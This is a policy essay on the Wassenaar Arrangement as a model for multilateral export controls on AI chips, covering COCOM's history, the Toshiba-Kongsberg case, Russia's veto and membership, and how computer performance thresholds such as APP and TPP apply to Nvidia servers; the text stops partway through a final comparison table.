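# The Wassenaar Arrangement as a model and a warning for multilateral export controls on AI hardware

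## What the Wassenaar Arrangement is and how it replaced COCOM

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and which civilian goods with military uses their firms need a government licence to export. It began work in 1996 and takes its name from the Dutch town near The Hague where its founders negotiated it. It replaced COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the communist states during the Cold War. Its members include the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but also India, South Africa and Russia. The Arrangement is the nearest existing model for multilateral controls on AI hardware, which includes the chips that train and run AI models, the servers built from them and the machines that make the chips.

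### One export

Suppose a German firm wants to sell a milling machine to a shipyard abroad. The machine cuts metal along five axes at once, so it can shape propellers for ferries or submarines. That makes it a dual-use item, meaning a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The firm checks Germany's control list, which uses technical criteria, such as the number of axes or the precision of the cut, to define which items need an export licence. If the machine meets the criteria, the firm applies to its government for a licence.

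Officials then decide whether to grant a licence for the sale. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a chapter the Arrangement's Secretariat wrote for the World Trade Organization, they may consider the country of destination, the security of the surrounding region, the sensitivity of the item, the buyer's credentials and the buyer's stated use.

Refusing an export licence achieves little if the buyer can get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controls, a problem officials call foreign availability. This gives supplier states, the states whose firms make or sell the item, a reason to work from the same list of controlled items. An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that do this. Each member still issues its own licences under its own law. The members write the common list by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

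### COCOM and its veto

The United States and its allies created COCOM in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc, and later applied its controls to China as well. Membership grew to 17 countries: every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) describes a small operation, with about 20 staff in an annex of the US embassy in Paris and weekly consultations in a basement room.

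COCOM members kept three lists, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods. All members had to agree to add or remove an item, and the dual-use list, called the Industrial List, caused most of the disputes. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) gives three tests for including a good on the Industrial List. A good qualified if its main use was in making arms, if it contained special know-how that would significantly help an arms maker, or if the communist states had a shortage of it that kept them from making arms properly and that they were unlikely to overcome.

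COCOM controlled individual sales more tightly than any later regime. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union first asked its own government, which could decide alone on roughly the less sensitive half of the Industrial List. For the rest, a government that favoured the sale sent an "exception request" to Paris. The members had eighteen days to decide, plus two more weeks if they needed them, and any one of them could block the sale.

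In committee minutes held by the CIA, the British delegation proposed that the exporting country use its own judgement, taking full account of the committee's views, while the US delegation asked for unanimous agreement. By the 1980s, unanimity was the rule in COCOM. Wassenaar's founders eventually chose a formula close to the British one.

COCOM had no legal force. It was a gentlemen's agreement with no penalty for breaking it, and each government decided for itself which cases to submit to the committee in Paris. Wrubel describes the case of Cyril Bath, an American toolmaker that applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because comparable machines were coming from France, and sent the case to COCOM. The French had exported theirs without asking anyone. Because they never admitted it, the other members had no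 French precedent to follow and rejected the American request.

COCOM relied on American pressure for much of what its rules could not achieve. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States denied aid to any country that let strategic goods through to the embargoed states. It also required foreign firms to get American permission before they re-exported certain goods of US origin. No other member did this, and some regarded it as an infringement of their sovereignty. East-West trade accounted for 1.7% of US exports in the early 1980s, compared with 2 to 6% of the total trade of the larger European countries, so those countries had more to lose. Wrubel writes that until 1987 the United States overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressure might cause COCOM to collapse.

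### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

A sale of milling machines ended that tolerance. The Soviet Union had learned from a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy submariner, that the Americans could track its submarines by their propeller noise. To make smoother, quieter propellers, it needed better machine tools. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a company 50.8% owned by the electronics group Toshiba. The 1981 contracts covered four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high, for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them.

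COCOM's rules forbade selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg evaded this rule. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian facility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for less sophisticated equipment. Both companies got licences, and the machines went into a Leningrad shipyard. Four five-axis machines followed, disguised as drilling machines.

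Nobody at COCOM in Paris vetoed the sale because nobody there saw it. A veto over exceptional sales only works if exporters describe their sales truthfully or officials at home check them. In Japan, a single ministry did all the licensing with no outside review, and none of its inspectors questioned the application. The Reagan administration similarly attributed the real problem to "the shortcomings of national export control systems" in a September 1987 statement (Reagan Library, 1987). This was not the only lapse. Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

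The discovery came late and partly by luck. In one account, an employee of the Japanese trading firm tried to blackmail his colleagues and, when they did not pay, wrote to COCOM at the end of 1985. Pentagon officials maintained they had worked it out from a series of clues. The case became public in April 1987.

The harm the machines did is hard to estimate. One Pentagon official put the cost of restoring the American lead at $25 to $30 billion, while King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion. Soviet engineers were also making submarines quieter on their own. The political damage is clearer. Members of Congress wanted to ban Toshiba's products, and one of them smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and offered to double its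 licensing staff. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. COCOM itself could not impose sanctions. Its members tightened their own controls under pressure from a much larger ally, the United States.

### From COCOM to Wassenaar

The Soviet Union's collapse left COCOM without its target, and several members were dissatisfied with it for other reasons. According to Lipson, they worried about their exporters' competitiveness and thought the United States dominated the committee, while Washington itself had come to think that the embargo was slowing the conversion of Russia's defence industry to civilian work. Accounts differ on who initiated the decision to end COCOM. The American delegation traced it to a meeting of Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld credited a German demand. Few governments wanted to abandon export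 controls altogether, however, because they had learned after the 1991 Gulf War how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced, partly with imported technology.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) give the official sequence of events. On 16 November 1993, in The Hague, COCOM's 17 members agreed to end it and set up a successor, provisionally called the "New Forum". COCOM ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, before the successor was ready. Governments kept applying the old lists at their own discretion, in a period that some called "NoCom". Six countries that had cooperated with COCOM without being members (Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland) joined the talks. Russia and four of its former allies joined in September 1995, after a long dispute over Russian arms sales to Iran. On 19 December 1995 the negotiators, by then from 28 states, announced the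 agreement at the Peace Palace in The Hague.

The first plenary meeting, in Vienna in April 1996, broke down because Russia and the other delegations could not agree on when a state should report that it had approved a sale that another member had refused. A second session on 11 and 12 July settled nearly everything, and 33 founding members adopted the Initial Elements, the Arrangement's basic document. The new control lists took effect on 1 November. Nine more states have joined since, most recently India in December 2017.

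The plan to drop COCOM's veto over exports came before Russia joined the new body. Officials planning the successor met in Helsinki in December 1993, almost two years before Russia had a seat. NonPro Archive's *Pages 7-16 from FCO 177-1303* (2023), which summarises a document on that meeting, describes a plan under which each government would decide on its own transfers and no state or group of states would be a target. The planners may have had Russia's entry in mind, but COCOM's own members were also tired of having their sales blocked.

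COCOM got a successor even though American power over its allies had declined. This is contrary to hegemonic stability theory, a school of thought in international relations which holds that a regime lasts only while one very powerful state bribes or forces the others to take part. The United States was the driving force behind the new body, officials told RFE/RL (1996), but Lipson doubts that it could have coerced anyone, because a threatened trade war would have hurt Americans too much to be believable. It also failed to get all it wanted, as when France and Germany resisted naming states such as Iran and Iraq as targets. Lipson concludes that security, commercial interest and shared norms each explain part of the outcome. This is only one case, and he was writing when the Arrangement was about three years old, but it suggests that supplier states can found a regime without anyone forcing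 them to, and that they will probably ask for looser obligations in return. Paul Freedenberg, who had run export controls under Reagan, likewise told Congress that the successor would have far less discipline than COCOM because of how the allies felt about American domination.

### A new purpose

COCOM's members had controlled exports mainly by destination. Wassenaar's members say they want to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use items, meaning build-ups large or advanced enough to upset regional or global security. They set out this aim in the Initial Elements, reproduced in the Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011), where they also declare that the Arrangement is not aimed at any particular country or bloc and should not hinder genuine civil trade. In 2001 they added the aim of keeping these items from terrorists.

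The Initial Elements do not define a destabilising accumulation. In 1998 members adopted guidance on how to analyse one, which each government applies for itself. Members did have particular countries in mind in the early years, and Lipson names Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as informal targets. COCOM's members argued about which machines were dangerous but seldom about who the adversary was. Because Wassenaar has no formally named adversary, its members can agree that a machine is dangerous and still disagree completely about who should not have it.

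### How the Arrangement works

The Plenary, made up of all members, makes the decisions. It normally meets once a year, in December, and its chair rotates annually. The General Working Group deals with policy and the Experts Group with the control lists, both under the Plenary, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. Licensing and enforcement officers meet once a year to compare cases and methods. A small Secretariat in Vienna, which had about ten staff in the late 1990s, supports this work but does not issue licences or carry out inspections.

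A new control therefore starts as a proposal from members, goes through technical discussion in the Experts Group and reaches the Plenary, where one objection can stop it. If it passes, each government writes it into national law. The Arrangement has two public lists. The Munitions List has 22 categories of military equipment. The dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, including electronics and computers, with annexes for items members consider sensitive or very sensitive. Members also tell each other about certain transfers and about licences they have refused, but a refusal by one does not oblige the others to refuse.

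These commitments are politically but not legally binding. A government that fails to control the listed items may face complaints, embarrassment and perhaps less cooperation from other members, but it has broken no treaty and no court can rule against it. Exporters are bound by the law of their own country. A footnote to the Initial Elements shows how much room this leaves governments. The text commits members to control every item on the lists, yet Russia and Ukraine recorded in the footnote that they see the dual-use list as a "reference list" to help in selecting goods. France was also part of the footnote until 2009.

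| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named state; "destabilising accumulations" |
| Decision rule | Unanimity | Consensus |
| Veto over single exports | Yes, for the more sensitive listed items | No; each government decides alone |
| Legal force | None; a gentlemen's agreement | None; a political commitment |

The founders thus gave up the veto over each other's sales, so a member that dislikes another's export to a third country can only complain. They kept the veto over rules, and any one of the 42 members can stop the group from adopting a proposed control.

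Three other regimes work in a similar way, each for one kind of weapon. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe them all as informal groups whose guidelines are only politically binding. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which seven states formed after India's first nuclear test in 1974, covers nuclear materials and technology and has 48 participants. The Australia Group dates from 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq's chemical weapons programme had used Western supplies. Its 43 participants control goods for making chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries founded in 1987, has 35 members and covers missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

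### AI chips and the machines that make them

AI chips do very many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. Developers link many thousands of them in data centres. Chipmaking equipment deposits, prints and etches circuits on silicon wafers and inspects the result. Both the chips and the equipment are dual-use. The same chip can help a hospital read scans or an army choose targets. Firms in only a few countries make the most advanced chips and machines, so a few governments acting together could control most of the supply, but any one of them could undermine the controls by selling what the others refuse to sell. This is the usual argument for a regime of supplier states, and it applies to milling machines in the same way. Wassenaar's lists already have categories for electronics and computers, but a new entry needs the consent of every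 member, including Russia. Brockmann and Héau report that some researchers and former officials, mainly American, have therefore proposed a fifth regime.

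## Choosing the members, and living with one that cannot be removed

Any state can apply to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. In an appendix to the Initial Elements, the founders listed three factors for members to consider: whether the applicant makes or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it keeps to the main non-proliferation treaties and the guidelines of the other regimes, and whether its export controls are fully effective. In 2003 members added a fourth, whether the applicant already uses the Arrangement's control lists as a reference for its own. Guidelines adopted in 2014 encourage applicants to submit a dossier on what they produce, how many licences they have issued and for which destinations, how much controlled trade passes through their territory, and how they punish violations.

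An applicant can do well on every point on the written list and still fail, because every existing member must consent to each admission. The list also leaves out a condition that Washington had insisted on, which Davis (1996) described in *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, a speech she gave as US under secretary of state for arms control. Every member had to have a national policy of not selling arms, or sensitive technology for military use, to Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea. The condition mattered most for Russia, which was supplying Iran with tanks and submarines.

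### How Russia got in

Disagreements about Russia's membership had stalled talks among 23 states on a successor to COCOM for more than a year, Odessey (1995) reported for the US Information Agency in *No Agreement Yet on Bringing Russia into Post-COCOM Regime*. The United States objected mainly to Russian arms sales to Iran, but it did not want to exclude Russia permanently. "It's everybody's goal to have Russia in the regime," Davis said after a meeting of the former COCOM members, according to The Moscow Times' *Arms Sales Criticized*, but the sales had to stop first.

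On 30 June 1995 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed an aide-memoire, a written understanding less formal than a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal* sets out the terms. Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would finish delivering on the old ones by the end of 1999. It handed over a list of pending orders so that it could not later pass off new sales as old ones. In exchange, the United States supported Russia as a founding member and assured it that it would not face US sanctions over the listed contracts. A State Department spokesman announced that the two countries had resolved the issue "completely", as the Clinton Presidential Library's *Russian American Aide Memoire* records. Russia joined the talks ten weeks later.

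Davis cited the Gulf War to argue for including Russia. Iraq had built up its forces with purchases from East and West, and she argued that often the only limit on such a buyer was what it could pay. If only Western suppliers had belonged to the new group, a future Iraq could have bought from Russia instead. Davis also expected the six largest arms suppliers (the United States, Britain, Russia, France, Germany and Italy) to consult each other more closely than the rest, and hoped they would agree on how to treat the Middle East and South Asia. Much of her argument relied on peer pressure. She thought that once governments had to report their sales, they would make only sales they were prepared to defend to the other members.

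The April 1996 plenary was an early test of this idea, and it went badly. Diplomats quoted by the Jamestown Foundation blamed Russia, which refused to tell the other members about its arms sales to states the West regarded as pariahs. One diplomat said the agreement would cut into the only markets where Russia could sell its weapons. Under the text they finally adopted in July, members report deliveries of major arms to non-members every six months, so the others may learn of a sale too late to object.

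Members other than Russia also wanted weak rules. Davis admitted that no other country supported the United States' request for notice before a transfer took place. More than a year after the Arrangement began work, both France and Russia still opposed anything beyond the existing exchange of information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Still Impede Wassenaar Export Control Regime at Plenary*. A group without Russia would probably have had somewhat stronger rules but would not have been another COCOM.

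The bargain over Iran only partly held. In 1999 Russia told the United States that it would miss the deadline for the old contracts, and it kept delivering arms in 2000 despite American objections. Iran also began to receive five transport helicopters that were reportedly not on the agreed list. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Russia made roughly $200 million in new arms agreements with Iran between 1996 and 1999. Anthony Cordesman, a former adviser to Senator John McCain, considered the breaches minor and of little military importance, and the State Department maintained that Russia had signed no new contracts for advanced weapons. Late in 2000, Russia moved to withdraw from the 1995 agreement. The Clinton administration responded by warning of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association.

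The prospect of membership had probably restrained Russia for several years. Once Russia joined, the other members had no benefit left to withhold. The United States could still threaten sanctions under its own law, but it could no longer threaten Russia's membership.

### Later applicants

India's admission in 2017 shows how flexible the criteria are. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the treaties the founders listed, and it had long distrusted export control regimes because it thought they kept advanced technology from countries like itself. President Obama announced American support for its bid during a visit in November 2010. Seven years later all 41 members agreed to admit it, including Russia and the United States, which by then had poor relations with each other but good relations with India.

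China applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime during the 2000s. SIPRI explained in June 2026 that the applications stalled because members remained concerned about China's record on proliferation and China in turn lost interest. The applications are still pending, and SIPRI suggests that members review them. Members had doubts about Russia too, but they let it join and cannot now remove it.

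Cyprus is the only member of the European Union outside the Arrangement. The most likely reason is an objection from Turkey, which is a member and does not recognise the Cypriot government. If so, the objection is unrelated to the quality of Cypriot export controls. Being outside the Arrangement leaves Cyprus with no say in writing the Arrangement's list, but it makes little difference to what Cyprus controls, because Cyprus has to apply the EU's common dual-use list, which is based on the lists of the four regimes.

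Montenegro, a NATO member that hopes to join the EU, began its bid about ten years ago. Its government maintains that it meets all the formal conditions and that "Russia has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time", according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), which carries an RFE/RL report. The Russian embassy did not respond to questions, so this is one side's account, but it is plausible. Relations between the two countries have been tense since Montenegro moved towards NATO, and the European Commission has written that one participating country, which it did not name, blocked Albania's accession. Serbia, which is on much better terms with Moscow, is also waiting, according to a military analyst quoted in the Geopost article. That fits the Montenegrin claim that Russia is holding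 up new members in general, not just those it dislikes.

The block also affects Montenegro's bid to join the EU, which has made joining the Arrangement one of the tasks on the way to membership. Russia therefore has some influence over a process in which it has no formal part. At the December 2025 plenary, members "reviewed the progress of current membership applications", according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), but admitted nobody. Because their discussions are confidential, a government can keep an applicant out for years without having to explain why in public.

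### Why the others cannot expel Russia

The Initial Elements have no clause on expulsion, suspension, or withdrawal. Under the consensus rule, Russia would have to agree to its own removal. Members have amended the document several times and could add an expulsion clause, but that would also require consensus.

Russia is unlikely to leave voluntarily. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late 2024 paper by Junusova and Reinsch at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives three reasons: membership supports Russia's international status, lets it make sure that the Arrangement does not turn against it, and lets it veto proposals that would harm its economy or security. A smaller benefit is that members notify each other of licences they refuse for exports to non-members, so the procedure does not cover refusals of exports to Russia. Members can still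 refuse exports to Russia under their own laws, and many now do.

CSIS cites Venezuela as one of the few cases in which a multilateral body has shut out a member. Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, suspended it in 2016 and then indefinitely in 2017, over the breakdown of its democracy and its human rights record. Mercosur's members had already agreed on a procedure for such cases in the 1998 Ushuaia Protocol. The other members decide by consensus whether to suspend a state where democracy has broken down, and that state takes no part in the decision. Venezuela had accepted this rule before the other members applied it. The Arrangement's founders agreed on no similar rule, and Russia has no reason to accept one now.

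The obstacle to suspending Russia over its objection is political, since no court could order the other 41 members to readmit its delegation. All 41 would have to agree, and each would give up some of its own protection, because a group that has ignored one objection can ignore another. India or Turkey might well prefer a Russian veto to that precedent. CSIS warns that an attempt to exclude Russia could alienate other members and leave a regime that is "minus several". Russia could also cause trouble during the dispute, for instance by refusing to approve the annual budget.

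Another option is for the other members to leave and form a new group, much as COCOM's members did in 1994. Nothing in the Initial Elements prevents this, and the new group could adopt the existing lists on its first day. CSIS sees two main obstacles. Many countries refer to the Wassenaar dual-use list in their own laws, so dissolving the Arrangement could undermine those laws, and European governments fear that a new body would openly target China. Starting again was also slow last time, when COCOM's members needed more than two years to get new lists into force, largely because they could not agree on who should belong. Doing so again would reopen that question for every current member, including those that would rather not choose between Russia and the West.

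The remaining option is informal exclusion, in which Russia keeps its seat and its veto while the others adopt some of the blocked controls through their own laws. In September 2026, for example, the European Commission added items to the EU's list that included commitments EU members had accepted within the Arrangement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). This approach needs no vote and gives no member a reason to leave, but Russia still hears what the others propose and can still keep out new members.

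### Broad or like-minded

Supporters of broad membership point to how many countries use the control lists. György Molnár, who heads the Secretariat, calls the lists a global standard and a public good (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, a speech to parties to the Arms Trade Treaty). The Arrangement holds regular talks with 45 countries outside it, and Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without being members. SIPRI connects this reach with legitimacy, because the regimes' controls apply to all destinations and serve a shared security purpose. In its view, controls aimed at particular states could damage the regimes' standing. Broad membership also reduces foreign availability, the supply of comparable goods from countries that do not control them. The forum can be useful even when members cannot reach a decision. In Vienna, members have discussed controls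 on semiconductors and quantum computers that Russia would not accept, and several then adopted those controls nationally.

But some of these benefits do not require Russia's membership. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, follows much of the list without being a member. Russia has never belonged to the Australia Group, yet many non-members use that group's lists too. The Australia Group's task is easier, because treaties ban chemical and biological weapons and hardly any government will defend helping to make them. Since no treaty bans fast computers, a list of AI chips written only by American allies would probably meet more suspicion than a list of nerve-agent ingredients.

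The case for a like-minded group rests on trust and speed. Governments will not share intelligence about a smuggling network with a member they suspect of running one. According to CSIS, adding a new technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, and smaller coalitions are often better at sharing information and deciding promptly. Three years is long enough for several new generations of AI chips to reach the market.

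The benefit of a smaller group would depend on what its members agree on. COCOM's members were allies with a common adversary, yet French firms sold metal presses to the Soviet Union and Toshiba Machine sold it milling machines. Today the United States and most European governments agree about Russia but much less about China, the country that matters most for AI hardware. SIPRI also notes that negotiations over new list items can take a long time even without a Russian veto.

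Broad membership matters most when many countries can supply an item, as with rifles or machine tools. When only a few can, a small group gives up less, if it includes all of them. But even a small group would need a way to remove a member. In 1995 the United States saw Russia as a difficult partner that was moving in the right direction, and it had a signed promise to support that view. Governments founding a new regime could misjudge a partner just as badly. They would have to agree on a removal rule before admitting anyone, while no government yet had a reason to veto it.

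## Writing the control list, with computers as the example

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement revise their control list every year. Most of the bargaining concerns wavelengths, wattages and processor speeds, and much of it is between allies. The entry for fast computers, numbered 4A003 on national lists, is the Arrangement's closest equivalent to a control on AI chips. Members had trouble keeping it up to date long before Russia began to block anything.

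### From a proposal to national law

In *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) reconstructed the procedure for changing the control list from interviews with delegates and Secretariat officials. A change begins in winter, when officials in one country choose an item and fill in a thirteen-section form. They give the current text, their proposed text and the reason for the change, and state whether suppliers outside the Arrangement sell the item and whether governments could realistically control it. Many ideas come from industry, especially ideas for loosening controls.

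Evans reproduces one such form, a February 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, without the country's name. The list then covered certain efficient lasers only above 100 watts, and the proposal lowered the limit to 5 watts for those with a very narrow bandwidth. Soldiers could carry such lasers, run them on batteries and dazzle anyone looking through a magnifying gunsight. Firms had started selling them only four months earlier, and only in the United States. The words "fibre laser" appear in the proposal's title but not on the list, which defines items by measurable properties such as wavelength and power.

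Governments share their proposals in early March. The Experts Group then meets for two weeks and reviews about 60 proposals in an average year, while small technical groups discuss the disputed ones. At the end of the meeting, each state gives its position on every proposal. Governments negotiate over the summer, in pairs or in informal meetings, and the Experts Group meets for another two weeks in autumn. Proposals that all the experts accept go to the December plenary. A proposal that fails can return the next year, but by an unwritten rule its sponsor has to withdraw and rework it after three years.

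The new text then has to enter national law. Countries that use the Wassenaar list directly can do this at once, while others need almost a year to translate it or fit it into a list with a different structure. The EU's 2025 update implemented the Wassenaar list dated 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). *EU updates Dual-Use Control List*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the update took effect on 15 November 2025. If officials had drafted a proposal in January 2024 and everyone had accepted it at the first attempt, it would have reached EU exporters 22 months later.

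The United States is not much faster. It published its rule for the December 2022 changes on 18 October 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Before the United States can raise its computer threshold, the president must also report to Congress. Members agreed on a higher threshold in December 2009, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US dual-use controls, could not change its rules until the report came in February 2011.

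### What qualifies for the list

The founders agreed on selection criteria in 1994, and members amended them in 2004 and 2005. The text is in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018). A dual-use item must be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members also evaluate it against four further points:

- whether buyers can get it from countries outside the Arrangement (foreign availability);
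- whether governments can control its export effectively;
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively;
- whether another regime already controls it, in which case it should normally stay off the list.

The criteria have no set weights or thresholds. Evans found that governments usually justify tightening a control by citing a security need, and loosening one by arguing that the item no longer meets one of the criteria. An item can therefore come off the list because too many suppliers sell it, even if it is still as useful to an army as before.

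Listed items fall into three tiers, starting with a basic list that contains all of them. The Sensitive List covers key elements that are "directly related" to advanced conventional military capabilities and whose spread would significantly undermine the Arrangement's aims. The Very Sensitive List is a subset of the Sensitive List and covers elements "essential" to the most advanced capabilities. Members expect different levels of care from each other in licensing depending on the tier, and their recommended practice for the top tier is to examine every sale individually.

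Members also have drafting guidelines, which were confidential until Evans printed them. The guidelines advise against "subjective controls", which treat the same item differently depending on its use. An exporter can look up a laser's power but not a buyer's intentions. The list still contains some subjective controls. One note, for example, exempted certain microprocessors if they were for civilian cars or trains.

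Choosing the property to measure can be harder than agreeing that an item is dangerous. In 2004 the United States wanted to tighten controls on focal plane arrays, the heat-sensing chips inside thermal cameras. No delegation denied that the arrays had military uses, but British firms warned their government that the American proposal would also cover garage-door openers and the sensors that count people in shops. Most of the experts wanted a threshold based on performance. According to a British consultant whom Evans interviewed, they could not agree on how to measure an array's sensitivity, let alone on a number.

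The Americans started to compromise when they learned that Britain was prepared to veto the change. The talks lasted until the night before the plenary. The notes on thermal cameras grew from 12 lines to 63, and one of them exempted cameras that take no more than nine frames per second, a figure for which Evans found little scientific basis. The threat of a veto probably improved the control in this case, because it made the Americans consider products they had overlooked. But few exporters could read the resulting text without help.

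### How the computer threshold aged

COCOM controlled every digital computer until 1969. That year its members introduced a speed measure called the processing data rate, and exporters became likely to get a licence for machines below 8 million bits per second. The threshold stayed in place for sixteen years. When members finally printed the definition of the processing data rate in 1985, it ran to nine pages. A US Commerce Department official predicted that it would "probably take us years to figure out what they say".

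In September 1991 they replaced it with composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP covered both whole-number and fractional arithmetic and adjusted for word length, the number of bits in the numbers a processor handles. The computer engineer Gordon Bell called it "a bureaucrat's delight" that bore no relation to how fast a machine did real work.

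The first CTP threshold was 12.5 MTOPS. Wassenaar inherited the measure, and by 2002 the threshold had risen through 260, 710, 2,000, 6,500 and 28,000 to 190,000. It had doubled every nine or ten months on average, while computers took 18 to 24 months to double in speed. Members were raising it faster than the technology improved because they had begun to base it on what shops sold instead of what an adversary could do with a computer. Since a change could take two years or more to go from proposal to law, delegates had to guess how fast an ordinary machine would be when the change became law. One official told Evans that a games console met the 1996 definition of a supercomputer.

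Clusters made the guessing pointless, because a buyer who wanted more speed could add more machines. In 1994 Donald Becker and Thomas Sterling answered a NASA call for a fast computer costing under $50,000 by connecting 16 ordinary machines with a standard network, and anyone could copy the idea. Foreign suppliers were also catching up. When a licence for an American Cray supercomputer took too long, India built its own. Computers were still as useful for designing weapons, but they now failed two of the criteria, foreign availability and controllability.

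Commercial rivalry made matters worse. The United States argued for low thresholds in Vienna and then allowed its own firms to export much faster machines under general licences, which cover many sales at once. European firms could not do the same, because EU law used the Wassenaar threshold. According to two delegates, members eventually agreed in an unpublished statement to stop such practices.

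In December 2005 members replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only high-precision arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the change to American exporters on 24 April 2006 through *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau gives the first threshold as 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS (WT), where one teraFLOPS is a trillion calculations per second. Members did not expect APP to stop a determined buyer. Evans describes APP, together with controls on the software and know-how for building a supercomputer, as a way to catch only the most blatant attempts to buy one.

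| Date | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Processing data rate | 8 million bits per second |
| September 1991 | CTP | 12.5 MTOPS |
| 2002 | CTP | 190,000 MTOPS |
| December 2005 | APP | 0.75 WT |
| Early 2010s | APP | 3 WT |
| Until December 2021 | APP | 29 WT |
| Since December 2021 | APP | 70 WT |

The last step is in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021). The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), dated 16 December, still used 70 WT, and the chair's statement on that month's plenary mentions updates to the controls on lasers, cameras and paragliders but none to those on computers. Non-members also use the figure, including Hong Kong, whose Trade and Industry Department appears to have adopted it in 2023.

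A threshold that stays still normally becomes stricter, because each year more products exceed it. For AI hardware the opposite has happened.

### What APP counts

APP measures how fast a computer can add and multiply numbers that are at least 64 bits long. Scientists need this precision to simulate weather or nuclear explosions, where small rounding errors can build up. The formula is a weighted sum over all the processors in the machine:

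APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the processor's peak rate, which is the number of 64-bit operations it performs per cycle divided by the length of a cycle. Operations on shorter numbers don't count, so a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an R of zero. W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other kind. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs at least two vector units and eight registers (small stores for the numbers in use) that hold 64 numbers each.

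The result also depends on which processors belong to the same computer. Exporters must add up processors on the same piece of silicon, and processors that share memory and are designed to work together. Processors share memory if any of them can reach any memory location through hardware alone. Exporters do not add up processors that communicate over a local network or any link that software controls.

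A data centre with a thousand servers on a network therefore counts as a thousand separate computers. This was a sensible concession in 2005, when governments had accepted that they could not stop anyone from building a cluster, but developers now train large AI models on such clusters. The computer entry covers some equipment for linking machines at high speed but exempts ordinary network adapters.

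### Two Nvidia servers

AI models tolerate rough arithmetic. Developers train and run them mostly with numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which chips can process much faster. American regulators therefore created a different measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which Britain has also adopted. The UK government defines it for a single chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because makers count each step as two operations, so TPP is the speed on the datasheet multiplied by the bit length. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. If a chip's speed varies with bit length, the highest TPP counts. Exporters ignore the higher speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros.

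The United States set its main threshold at 4,800 in October 2023, with lower thresholds for chips that are fast for their area. Britain's threshold is 6,000. Both countries also control computers that contain a listed chip, so they do not need a rule for adding up the performance of several chips.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, and its B300, from 2025, come in servers with eight chips each. Nvidia lists the H100's peak 64-bit speed as 67 teraFLOPS, or 536 for the server. It lists only about 10 teraFLOPS for the whole B300 server. Since the chips in a server can read each other's memory through Nvidia's links, the rule on shared memory appears to require adding up their speeds. The table shows APP at both weights because it is debatable whether such chips meet the definition of a vector processor.

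| | Eight-chip H100 server | Eight-chip B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed of the server | 536 teraFLOPS | about 10 teraFLOPS |
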